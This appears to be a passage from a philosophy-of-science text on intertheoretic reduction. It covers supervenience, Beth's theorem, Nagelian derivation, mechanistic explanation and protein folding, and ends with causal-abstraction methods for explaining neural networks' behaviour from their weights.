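- William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely use findings about monkey brains to identify areas in human brains. This would make little sense if the two species performed the same functions in quite different ways. They suspected that philosophers find large differences because they describe pain coarsely and brains finely.
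- Mriganka Sur's group redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see with it, though less sharply. Different tissue had taken over the function, but it had also come to resemble normal visual tissue.
- Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. More than 400,000 produced a realistic rhythm, some of them with very different connection strengths.

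The lobster result is good evidence that realizers can vary even within one species. However, all the simulated circuits obey the same equations with different parameter values, so a single lower-level theory describes them all.

Sometimes a better concept in T1 replaces the disjunction. An oven with no air in it contains radiation but no molecules, and it still has a temperature, so temperature cannot be mean molecular energy everywhere. Statistical mechanics defines 1/*T* for both gases and radiation as the rate at which entropy increases with energy at fixed volume, so temperature does not need a separate definition for each. A list of unlike realizers may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found what they share.

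### Why supervenience is not reduction

Philosophers who reject reduction often accept supervenience, the view that nothing can differ at the higher level without differing at the lower level. For example, if two pictures match in every physical detail, either both are well composed or neither is.

Supervenience implies that the lower-level facts settle the higher-level ones, but it does not specify how. Suppose that the state of someone's brain settles whether they are in pain. Even together with a complete theory of neurons, that claim does not entail that burns hurt, because it is equally compatible with burns being painless and the touch of a feather being painful. In Butterfield's example from ethics, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare both held that moral properties supervene on natural ones, but Moore thought moral properties were real and distinct from natural properties, while Hare was not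 a realist about them.

Supervenience does have one consequence for prediction. Sober shows that if the physical facts at a time settle all the higher-level facts at that time, adding the higher-level facts to a complete physical description cannot change the probability of any later event. But this result concerns complete descriptions of particular situations, and it does not show how to derive any higher-level law.

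Butterfield treats supervenience as reduction with definitions that may be infinitely long. To define "well composed", one would write out a complete physical description of every possible well-composed picture and join the descriptions with "or". If there are infinitely many, nobody could finish the definition or use it in an ordinary derivation.

### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that under certain conditions a finite definition must exist. The theorem concerns first-order logic, which can generalize about objects but not about properties. Let T be a theory that uses the vocabularies of both T1 and T2, and suppose for simplicity that T2 adds only one term, F. Suppose also that whenever two models of T contain the same objects and agree on T1's terms, they agree on which objects are F. Then T entails a sentence of the form "*x* is F exactly when *φ*(*x*)", where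 *φ* is a finite formula in T1's vocabulary. A standard proof runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of T that has a new term, F′, in place of F. Since T1's terms fix the extension of F, T and its copy together entail that every F is F′.
2. In first-order logic, whatever follows from a set of premises follows from finitely many of them. So there is a finite part *t* of T, with a copy *t*′, such that "*t*, and *x* is F" entails "if *t*′, then *x* is F′".
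3. By a theorem of William Craig, there is a formula *φ*(*x*) that follows from the first of these statements, entails the second, and uses only the terms they share. Those are the terms of T1.
4. T therefore entails that every F satisfies *φ*. Since *φ* does not contain F′, we can put F back in place of F′ in the second half, and T also entails that whatever satisfies *φ* is F.

Butterfield concludes that supervenience often amounts to reduction. The theorem sets no limit on the length of the definition *φ*, which may explain why mental and aesthetic properties seem to have no physical definition. He remarks that if a definition can be a billion pages long, nobody can be sure that none exists.

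The theorem requires T1's terms to fix F in every model of T, including models that no scientist had in mind. This can fail even in simple arithmetic. Let T1 describe the counting numbers with only the terms "zero" and "successor", and let T2 add that zero is even and that a number is even exactly when its successor is not. These axioms settle which ordinary numbers are even. But first-order axioms cannot exclude models with extra numbers that can't be reached by counting up from zero. Among these, "even" could apply to either of two alternating sets, so T1's terms do not fix it in every model. No finite first-order formula about zero and successor defines "even", though the infinite list "zero, or two, or four, and so on" does. If T1 also has a term for addition, a finite formula can define an even number as the sum of some number and itself.

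Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, who in 1975 stressed the theorem's importance for this debate, raised a similar difficulty. Theories rich enough to contain arithmetic usually have unintended models, and it is reasonable to leave these out when asking what is scientifically possible. But supervenience across only the remaining models does not guarantee a finite definition. Butterfield accepts this.

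Even where the theorem applies, it provides only connectability, the first of Nagel's two requirements. The definition of F follows from the combined theory, but T1 and that definition might not entail T2's laws, as in the wiremaker case.

### Laws with exceptions

The law about oxygen carriers is false as it stands, because horseshoe crabs have a haemocyanin that holds oxygen more tightly, not less, as their blood becomes more acidic. Fodor thought that laws in the special sciences typically have exceptions and assumed that the laws of basic physics have none. If each higher-level kind has a single physical counterpart, it is puzzling how a higher-level law could have exceptions, because exceptionless physical laws and exceptionless bridge laws would entail an exceptionless higher-level law.

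Multiple realization explains how the laws of a special science can have exceptions that break no physical law. An exception occurs when one realizer of the cause does not lead, by any physical law, to a realizer of the effect. The horseshoe crab's haemocyanin is such a realizer, and it breaks no law of chemistry.

As with Galileo's law, exceptions block the strict entailment of the law as stated, but not of a corrected law, T2*. Some carriers release hydrogen ions when they take up oxygen. Acidic blood contains more hydrogen ions, which push this reaction backwards, so the carrier gives up its oxygen more easily. Thermodynamics entails that any carrier, whatever it is made of, holds oxygen less tightly in more acidic blood if it releases hydrogen ions when it takes up oxygen. This corrected law needs no list of proteins, and it also accounts for the horseshoe crab, whose haemocyanin takes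 up hydrogen ions instead of releasing them.

Psychology may not allow such a neat correction. Fodor expected people to deviate often from psychological laws for physiological reasons that do not interest psychologists, such as fatigue or illness. A law that listed all these reasons might be as unwieldy as the disjunctions he objected to. Adding "other things being equal" is shorter, but, as with Mendel's law of segregation, the phrase is empty until someone specifies what counts as interference.

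### Counterfactuals about distributions

Other generalizations in the special sciences concern the distribution of outcomes in a population. For instance, labour economists ask how a higher minimum wage changes the spread of wages, not what a particular worker will earn. In *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, Zhang (2026) asks when a lower-level account would make explanations based on such generalizations redundant.

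In Zhang's sense, an outcome *Y*, such as a worker's pay, depends on a higher-level condition *X*, such as the minimum wage, if *Y* would have a different distribution under one value of *X* than under another. This is different from comparing observed wages in places with high and low minimum wages, because those places may differ in other ways too.

Zhang argues that a lower-level account makes a higher-level one redundant only if it can replace the higher-level account without loss. It must answer the same question about the same feature of the distribution, over the same range of background conditions and at the same level of detail. It must also be specified independently of the distribution it is meant to explain. A model that reproduced every worker's actual pay would fail this test if it had no implications for what people would have earned under a different minimum wage.

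Zhang also allows supervenience to be stochastic, so that the lower-level state fixes only the probabilities of the higher-level states. Beth's theorem would not apply in that case, because T1's terms would no longer fix T2's.

Zhang's test is compatible with reduction in the sense of Definition 3.11. If T1, D and A entail the distribution of wages under each possible minimum wage, they preserve the whole pattern, and Zhang accepts that a lower-level model could do this. The demand for an independent specification is close to the demand for independent evidence for A. But the test affects what T2 should include. A theory that covers only the wages people actually earned is much easier to derive than one that also covers what they would have earned under other policies, but economists usually want the second.

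## Whether deriving a theory explains it

Suppose that physics, with suitable definitions and extra assumptions, entailed how wages would respond to every possible minimum wage. Economists could then predict the response, but they might still not understand why it happens. Ernest Nagel thought a derivation would give them that understanding, because he took reduction to be a kind of explanation and explanation to be deduction from laws. Some of his critics deny that deriving a theory is sufficient to explain it, and others deny that it is necessary.

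### Derivations that do not explain

When the Sun stands at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Given the Sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, the height of the pole entails the length of the shadow and explains it. The length of the shadow also entails the height of the pole, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Sylvain Bromberger raised cases like this in the 1960s against the covering-law model.

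The problem also arises for laws. The gas law, *pV* = *kT*, and the bridge principle, 2*E*/3 = *kT*, together entail *pV* = 2*E*/3, a law about molecules. If the bridge principle is a definition, this derivation is a strong reduction of a mechanical law to thermodynamics under Definition 3.11. Yet the derivation leaves out the fact that the gas presses on the walls because its molecules bounce off them.

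Nagel knew that his two formal requirements allowed worthless derivations, so he added informal ones, including independent evidence for the premises. According to *Renormalization for Philosophers* (Butterfield and Bouatta 2014), he also required that any expression defining a term of T2 have its own role in T1. Mean kinetic energy qualifies, but a long list of unlike physical states joined by "or" does not. He also wanted T1 to be fertile, meaning that it adds to T2's laws or corrects them. In 1873, Johannes van der Waals used the kinetic theory to correct the ideal gas law by allowing for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide in a one-litre flask at 300 K, his equation gives a pressure of 22.4 bar, the ideal gas law gives 24.9, and the measured value is about 22. Finally, Nagel thought a reduction can come too early, when the higher-level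 science still needs to collect and classify its own facts.

These conditions help separate important reductions from trivial ones, but they do not solve the flagpole problem. There is excellent evidence for the gas law, and temperature plays a central role in thermodynamics, so the backward derivation meets at least the first two conditions. It is defective because it runs from effect to cause, and none of the conditions concerns causes.

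### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam, who had ranked the sciences with Oppenheim in 1958, argued in the 1970s that even a derivation in the right direction may not explain what it derives. He imagined a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why, since the peg covers at least 0.88 square inches seen from any angle, and the round hole has an area of only 0.79.

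In principle, someone could deduce which hole a wooden peg will pass through from the laws of particle physics and the positions of the peg's roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg reports Putnam's view that such a deduction would not be an explanation, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features rather than bury them in irrelevant information. If so, Nagel was wrong to suppose that whatever explains a fact also explains what that fact helps to explain. Particle physics could explain why the peg is rigid, and its rigidity could help to explain why it won't go through a round hole, without particle physics explaining why it won't go through.

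Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg passes through the square hole because it is green explains nothing, since its colour has no effect on whether it passes through. Putnam could answer that the particles are also irrelevant, because different particles in the same shape would have behaved the same way. But to show that the shape matters and the particles do not, one would also have to ask what would happen if the shape changed while every particle stayed as it was. That is impossible, so the test cannot show that the shape matters rather than the particles.

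Putnam was willing to count the particle story as an explanation, but a "terrible" one, because he thought better explanations are more general. Sober accepts that the particle story unifies less, since geometry gives one account of a wooden peg and a steel one, while particle physics gives two. He regards the choice between breadth and detail as a matter of taste. He says unification is a good reason to accept a theory, but here we already accept both accounts. Detail can also be useful. If two carcinogens in cigarette smoke cause tumours that respond to different treatments, a doctor will want to know which one the patient inhaled. Ross also approaches multiple realizability through causes, but thinks Sober's setup misses important aspects of it. On Ross's view, multiple realizability reflects a kind of causal complexity, common in biology, that does create problems for reductive explanation.

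Sober seems right that the particle story explains something, but choosing between the two accounts is not only a matter of taste, because they explain different things. The positions of the atoms in one peg explain why that peg passed, but not why pegs of that size pass in general. A better derivation would first establish that the atoms form a rigid cube 15/16 of an inch wide and then use geometry. It could have the same premises and conclusion as one that follows every atom through the hole, so Definition 3.11 does not distinguish them. Requiring that A contain no more information than the derivation needs would not help. The weakest premise that completes any derivation is the trivial conditional "if T1 and D, then T2", so logic alone cannot pick out the relevant information.

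Putnam's second argument was that the laws of a capitalist economy follow from physics only with added assumptions that are accidental from the standpoint of physics. Lugg answers that Kepler's laws of planetary motion also need such assumptions, for instance that the Sun is much heavier than the planets. Putnam's argument therefore rules out only a strong reduction. Putnam also worried that reductionism encourages people to think human nature cannot change, because the laws of physics do not change. Lugg points out that radios had improved greatly over half a century under the same laws.

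### Results that only a simulation delivers

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called a feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's parts, rules and circumstances, but only by simulating the system. One of his examples was John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton: a grid of cells that all change together at each step under a fixed rule. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

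In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the end ones have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours, so they become live. The row has turned into a column, and by the same reasoning the column turns back into a row. We can therefore conclude that the pattern will be a row after a million steps, without simulating them all.

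Now take a column of three live cells and add one cell to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell:

```
. X X
X X .
. X .
```

After one step there are six live cells, and after two there are seven. The pattern keeps changing for 1,103 steps and ends as 116 live cells in small groups that no longer affect one another. Six of these groups are "gliders", which travel across the grid forever. People found this out by running the game.

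The rules and the starting pattern entail the result. If the rules are T1, the starting pattern belongs in A, so a weakly emergent result can have a weak reduction. The simulation also traces every cause in order, so it explains the result at least as well as the particle account explains the peg. But it gives little idea of what would happen to a slightly different pattern, because if we move one cell, we have to run the game again to find out.

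"Only by simulation" is hard to define for a single pattern, since anyone can now look up the number 116. It makes more sense as a claim about general methods. Conway's game can imitate any computer, so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die. If a pattern does die out, simulating it will eventually show this. Simulation will also show that a pattern lives for ever if an earlier state recurs, as happens after two steps with the row of three. But some patterns live for ever without repeating a state, and for some of these no step of the simulation settles the question.

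### In principle and in practice

Premises can entail a conclusion even if no one can find the proof. Thomas Nagel (1998), in *Reductionism and Antireductionism*, uses "epistemological antireductionism" for the view that human minds could not grasp the ultimate physical explanation of most complex events, even if they knew all the laws. His example is the movement of a pianist's fingers during a Beethoven sonata. He regards the view as uncontroversial for many such events. Despite its name, it is compatible with epistemological reduction in the sense of Definition 3.11, which concerns what follows from a theory, not what people can work out. What people can work out also changes over time. Chemists had the periodic table long before physicists could explain it by the structure of atoms.

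Thomas Nagel finds it harder to decide whether some facts have no ultimate physical explanation. A complete physical account of a pianist's performance might explain why those exact movements occurred but not why the pianist hit those notes. To explain the notes, we need to know what would have led to them even if the physical details had been different. This supports Putnam, but Nagel adds that there may be no such general explanation. For example, if a father asks why all three of his sons died in a war, there may be only a separate explanation for each death.

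Practical limits matter more for explanation than for entailment. If true premises entail T2, T2 is true whether or not anyone can follow the derivation, but a derivation that nobody can follow does not help anyone understand T2. We also cannot easily be sure that such a derivation exists. Nobody has derived the behaviour of a peg from the positions of its atoms, and our confidence that someone could comes from the success of physics in much simpler cases.

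### Explaining by mechanisms

Muscles contract because the protein myosin pulls on filaments of another protein, actin. Each myosin molecule has a head that grips a filament, pulls it a few nanometres and lets go when it binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule. The head then grips the filament again further along. As many heads do this, the filaments slide past one another and the muscle shortens. The same account explains why a body stiffens after death. The ATP runs out, so the heads cannot let go.

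A mechanistic explanation of muscle contraction describes the parts, what they do and how they are organized, but it does not derive a theory of muscles from a theory of molecules. William Wimsatt argued in 1976 that scientists who explain something at a lower level usually look for mechanisms rather than derivations. In 1993 William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies for finding mechanisms, dividing what a system does into simpler operations and assigning each operation to a part. Carl Craver added a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism: changing the part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change what the part does. For example, blocking myosin weakens a muscle, and stimulating the muscle makes the myosin heads move.

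Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, argues that philosophers of biology should study such explanations and give up Ernest Nagel's framework. She grants his defenders nearly every repair, including laws with exceptions, corrected theories and bridge principles that are not identities. What remains is the idea that reduction is a logical derivation of one theory from another, and she thinks this fits biology badly. In her view, an account of reduction should:

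- capture the reductions that biologists actually achieve, and not only those possible in principle;
- account for how varied these are;
- distinguish reductive explanations from other explanations.

Kaiser shares the common complaint that biology has few fully stated theories to reduce. In her view, treating theories as sets of models does not solve this problem for Nagel's account, because it is then unclear what it means to derive one theory from another. His account also makes reduction all or nothing, whereas an explanation can be reductive in one respect and not in another.

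Kaiser's third criterion is the most damaging to Definition 3.11, because we can know that T1, D and A entail T2 without knowing whether A describes the parts of a system or its surroundings. Her first criterion is less of a problem, because she explicitly judges accounts of reduction by how well they describe scientific practice, and someone who asks which premises a result depends on has a different aim.

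### Protein folding as a test

To describe how an explanation can be reductive in one respect but not another, Hüttemann and Love (2011), in *Aspects of Reductive Explanation in Biological Science*, distinguish three features:

- Intrinsicality: the explanation cites only what is inside the system.
- Fundamentality: it cites only things or properties at a lower level than the system.
- Temporality: it explains a later state of the whole by an earlier state of the parts.

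What counts as inside depends on what researchers want to explain. If they want to explain why a heart speeds up, adrenaline is a molecular cause from outside the heart, so the explanation has fundamentality but lacks intrinsicality. If a neighbouring organ presses on an embryo's heart and changes its shape, the explanation lacks both. Explanations in physics often lack temporality. For example, we can explain a gas's energy at a given moment by adding up the energies of its molecules at that moment.

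Hüttemann and Love test these distinctions on protein folding. A cell makes a protein as a chain of amino acids, which has to fold into a particular shape before it can work. Francis Crick suggested in 1958 that the order of the amino acids alone probably determines the folding. Christian Anfinsen's group then unfolded an enzyme, ribonuclease, in a test tube and found that it folded back into its working shape by itself. The chain could not have reached this shape by trial and error. Anfinsen estimated that a chain of 149 amino acids has at least 4¹⁴⁹ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁸⁹. Trying them all, at a trillion per second, would take far longer than the age of the universe.

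Inside cells, however, many proteins need help from other proteins, called chaperones, to fold. Some chaperones enclose the chain in a cage, and for small proteins, changing the cage's volume can speed up folding. Hüttemann and Love conclude that the chain's own amino acids do not explain how it folds in a cell, so intrinsicality fails. They think fundamentality fails too, because a chaperone works through its folded shape, which is the kind of property the explanation was supposed to derive from amino acids.

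A reductionist will want to explain the chaperones by their amino acids as well, but chaperones need other chaperones to fold, which leads to a regress. Treating the whole cell as the system would put the chaperones inside it, but Hüttemann and Love object that this changes the question. They are right about intrinsicality. Their argument that fundamentality fails is less convincing, because it depends on excluding folded shapes from the lower level, and chaperones are molecules like any others. The regress is also harmless under Definition 3.11. A can include which folded chaperones are present, just as it included how chromosomes behave when Mendel's law was derived. The reduction is then weak, and how the first chaperones arose is a separate question.

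Predicting a protein's shape is different from explaining how the protein folds. According to Hüttemann and Love, the amino acid sequence can be enough to predict the shape even if the chain needs chaperones to reach it, partly because predictive models presuppose normal cell conditions. The contrast became sharper in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them. DeepMind trained it on known structures and related sequences from other species. It does not simulate folding, so even an accurate prediction does not show how the chain reaches its shape.

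### In defence of derivation

Nagel's account does not require theories to be stated in a formal language, so biologists' lack of formal theories is not an objection to it. This does not address the complaint that biologists seldom try to derive one theory from another.

Butterfield and Bouatta defend the account with a derivation that explains something physicists had attributed to luck. In quantum field theories, which describe particles and forces, straightforward calculations often give infinite answers. A theory is renormalizable if physicists can absorb the infinities into a finite number of constants, such as mass and charge, whose values they measure. Until about 1970, physicists required any acceptable theory to be renormalizable, and it seemed fortunate that such theories were so successful. Kenneth Wilson and others then found that the terms that make a theory non-renormalizable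 shrink at lower energies, many of them with the square of the energy. Such a term, if important at 10¹⁶ gigaelectronvolts, is about 10²⁴ times weaker at the 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts that today's accelerators reach. We should therefore expect a renormalizable theory to describe our experiments, almost regardless of which theory is true at very high energies.

Butterfield and Bouatta count the derivation of each low-energy theory as an approximate Nagelian reduction, and note that similar definitions work for many high-energy theories. They grant that the proofs are often not rigorous and that no single method covers every theory. But the example is a good answer to Putnam's complaint that derivations obscure what matters with irrelevant detail, because here the derivation itself shows that most of the detail is irrelevant.

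### Whether mechanisms bring reduction back

Mechanists often present their approach as an alternative to reduction. Molina Marchese (2026) argues in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that it is a form of reduction. On the non-reductive reading, parts cause changes in one another but constitute the whole rather than cause it, and the whole affects how the parts behave. The mind could then be a feature of the entire system, irreducible to any particular part. But to explain a mental function, mechanists divide it into operations, locate these in the brain and identify the function with a type of mechanism. According to Molina Marchese, the explanation depends on these type identities, which reductionists about the mind also seek.

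Molina Marchese thinks this is a problem for mechanists because many mental functions are spread across changing networks, and different networks can realize the same function. If mechanists give up fixed types, their models are useful descriptions but no longer identify the real parts that are supposed to explain the functions.

Mechanists seem committed to some identities. But an identity satisfies only connectability, the first of Ernest Nagel's requirements, and a mechanist can identify memory with a process in the brain without deriving any law of memory. The identity can also be limited in scope. For example, an account of how sea slugs learn to ignore a harmless touch does not imply that people learn by the same mechanism. The argument therefore shows that mechanistic explanation often includes an ontological reduction, but not that it includes an epistemological one.

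### What a derivation adds to a mechanism sketch

A mechanism sketch names some of a mechanism's parts and activities and leaves gaps for the rest. It can sound convincing even when the parts it names could not produce the phenomenon it is meant to explain, and working out its consequences can reveal this. In 1902 Julius Bernstein proposed that a nerve carries a signal when its membrane briefly lets all ions through. If so, the voltage across the membrane should drop to about zero. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured this voltage inside a squid's giant nerve fibre in 1939, it went about 40 millivolts past zero. The missing part turned out to be a selective flow of sodium into the cell.

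In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the sodium and potassium currents. They combined these with the laws of electricity and measurements of the fibre to derive a signal speed of 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. This is a weak reduction, with the equations for the currents included in A. The derivation adds to the sketch by testing whether the listed parts and activities are enough to produce roughly the right speed, and by making the other assumptions needed explicit.

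But the derivation does not explain why the membrane lets ions through when it does. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the form of their equations to fit their measurements, and they warned that the equations' success was not evidence for any particular mechanism. Craver has used the case to argue that equations can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. Biologists later found that the ions pass through channel proteins that open and close as the voltage changes. A derivation that put these proteins in A would also be a weak reduction under Definition 3.11, even though, unlike the 1952 derivation, it would include the parts that control the currents.

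## Reducing a neural network's behaviour to its weights

Researchers can read every part of an artificial neural network, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley could measure the currents in a squid's nerve but could not see what controlled them. Such a network is a function that a computer calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights and adds up the products. It then usually applies a rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Each resulting value is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. In a language model, the input is a text and the output is a probability for each possible next word.

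A neural network's weights, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and an input together entail every activation and the output. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) contrasts networks, whose detailed model we know perfectly, with brains and the weather, where nobody has access to the true detailed model.

The calculation gives one output for one input, but most interesting claims about a network are general, so the reduction is not yet complete. The claim "This model adds any two two-digit numbers correctly" covers 8,100 cases, so someone could check it by running them all. A claim about every 20-word text can't be checked this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ such texts. The weights may entail such a claim without anyone being able to show that they do, as with patterns in the Game of Life.

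Claims about how a network reaches its answers raise a further problem, because they can use terms that do not appear in a list of weights. For example, "The model adds the ones digits and carries the one" uses the term "carry". Even a complete table of the model's answers would not show whether it carries, because different methods of addition give the same sums.

### The parts of the derivation

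Definition 3.11 applies to networks if we assign its four parts as follows.

| Part | In the derivation of the gas law | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Newton's mechanics | The architecture and weights |
| T2 | The gas law | A claimed behaviour or algorithm |
| D | Temperature as mean molecular energy | The alignment map, which assigns states of the activations to the algorithm's variables |
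| A | Random molecular motion | Which inputs the network receives and how much error is acceptable |

Putting the weights in T1 rather than A is more useful here, because we can then see what we still have to add once we know everything about the network itself. One could object that the weights belong in A, since they are particular facts about one network, as the Earth's mass is a fact about one planet, and a general theory of networks would not contain them. On that view, nearly every reduction of a trained network's behaviour is weak.

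### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a small network takes two integers, *a* and *b*, and outputs *y* = *b* + 0.98 ReLU(*a* − *b*). Its one hidden neuron computes *h* = ReLU(*a* − *b*), and *b* also goes straight to the output. T2 is the claim that the network's rounded output is the larger of the two integers.

1. If *a* is no larger than *b*, then *h* = 0 and *y* = *b*, which is correct (T1).
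2. If *a* is larger, then *y* = *b* + 0.98(*a* − *b*) = *a* − 0.02(*a* − *b*) (T1).
3. *a* − *b* is at most 10 (A).
4. So *y* is at most 0.2 below the right answer, and rounding removes any error smaller than 0.5 (A).

For 17 and 7, the network outputs 16.8, which rounds to 17. For 37 and 7, which differ by 30, it outputs 36.4, which rounds to 36 and so matches neither input. Step 3 could use any limit on the difference up to 24, because at 25 the output falls exactly halfway between two integers.

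T2 is false of this network when *a* − *b* is 30, so the weights do not entail T2 for all integers. The derivation needs a premise about the inputs, which makes the reduction weak, although there can be good independent evidence for that premise. If the network compares marks out of ten, for example, we know without running it that the marks differ by at most 10. But if the school switches to marks out of a hundred, the derivation fails because the premise is no longer true, even though the network has not changed.

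As with Galileo's law, one can move the condition into the conclusion. "The network returns the larger of two integers, after rounding, whenever *a* − *b* is at most 24" follows from the weights alone, so this narrower claim has a strong reduction. How much error to tolerate is a decision about what counts as a correct answer, so one could also put it in D. If the tolerated error were only 0.1, *a* − *b* could be at most 5.

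So far T2 describes only outputs. Two different algorithms could find the larger number. The subtracting algorithm works out the lead (the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, or zero if it doesn't) and adds it to *b*. The comparing algorithm works out whether *a* is larger, stores "yes" or "no", and returns *a* or *b* accordingly. Both give the same answer for every pair of integers, so we have to look inside the network to tell which one it follows.

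For the inputs 3 and 7, *h* is 0. Replacing it with 10, its value for 17 and 7, changes the network's output to 7 + 9.8 = 16.8, which rounds to 17. The subtracting algorithm also gives 17 if someone sets its lead to 10. The comparing algorithm returns *a*, which is 3, if someone sets its stored answer to "yes". So the network behaves like the subtracting algorithm if *h* stands for the lead, but not like the comparing algorithm if a positive *h* stands for "yes". The match with the subtracting algorithm holds for every such replacement within the permitted range, because the two results differ by 0.02*h*, which is at most 0.2.

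### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalizes this test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value, usually from the values of other variables. A hard intervention replaces the rules for some variables with fixed values. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention in this framework.

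Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level one, and L*ᵢ* the low-level model after an intervention *i*. Run(L*ᵢ*) is the list of values that all its variables then take. H is an exact transformation of L if there are two maps, *τ* from low-level values to high-level values and *ω* from low-level interventions to high-level interventions, such that

*τ*(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*_ω_*₍*ᵢ*₎)

for every intervention *i* to which *ω* applies. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and running the algorithm. The maps may leave some low-level values and interventions untranslated, but they must cover all the high-level ones. The interventions must also be modular, so that changing one variable does not disturb a change to another.

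A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation whose maps meet stricter conditions. Each variable of H has its own group of variables in L, no two groups overlap, and a separate map for each group turns the group's values into values of the corresponding variable of H.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm uses variables *B*₁ for whether the first pair matches, *B*₂ for whether the second does, and *C* for whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. A network adapted from theirs takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1, so together they stand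 for *B*₁. Another two neurons do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The output is ReLU(|*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)), where *d*₁ is the sum of the first two neurons' values and *d*₂ the sum of the other two's. This is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and zero otherwise, so zero stands for "alike".

The abstraction depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If the first pair could differ by 200 and the second by 1, the output would again be 0.01, although neither pair matches.

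Trained networks are seldom this tidy, because the same neurons often help encode several variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation first, which re-describes the network with new variables in a way that can always be reversed, such as by rotating the axes of the activation space. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L from a permitted class. Geiger and colleagues propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

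The weights entail what a network would output if someone changed its activations, because one can run the remaining layers. Once the maps are fixed, every instance of the equation can therefore be calculated from the weights. An exact causal abstraction is in effect a strong reduction of the algorithm, provided that T2 includes what the algorithm would do under interventions as well as its ordinary outputs. Any assumption about inputs is made in choosing which interventions the maps cover.

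In practice, researchers test only a sample of interventions, and the match is rarely perfect. They run the network on a base input, replace part of its translated activations with the corresponding part from a source input, and check whether the output is what the algorithm implies. The share of successes is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search is a method in which a computer adjusts the map to maximise this accuracy. An earlier study by Geiger's group applied it to a network trained on the task with two pairs. No groups of neurons corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂, but a rotation revealed both variables. High accuracy on a sample is evidence for an abstraction but does not entail one, so extending the result to untested inputs requires a premise in A.

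### Maps that fit any network

If any translation at all is permitted, almost every network implements almost every algorithm that solves its task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
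- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works roughly because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the map can identify the input from its activations and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable has for that input. After an intervention, the map has to convert the new values back into activations that make the network give the same output as the algorithm. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and the definition allows a map that uses them.

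Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer can learn such maps. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs and compared three types of map: unaltered groups of neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps that were themselves neural networks. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer holds the two judgements in a usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

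They also used Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to all four, and the fit was perfect for untrained models.

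The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. Their weights therefore cannot entail that they pick the right name. The information that made the interventions succeed must have come largely from the map, which a computer had fitted to the algorithm's answers. A sham premise in A can make any theory weakly reducible to any other, and here an unrestricted D has the same effect while looking like a definition.

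### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations.

A common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its neurons. One study found 85 circuits whose outputs were all correct. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, about 45,500 in all. The opposite strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interventions. The study tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

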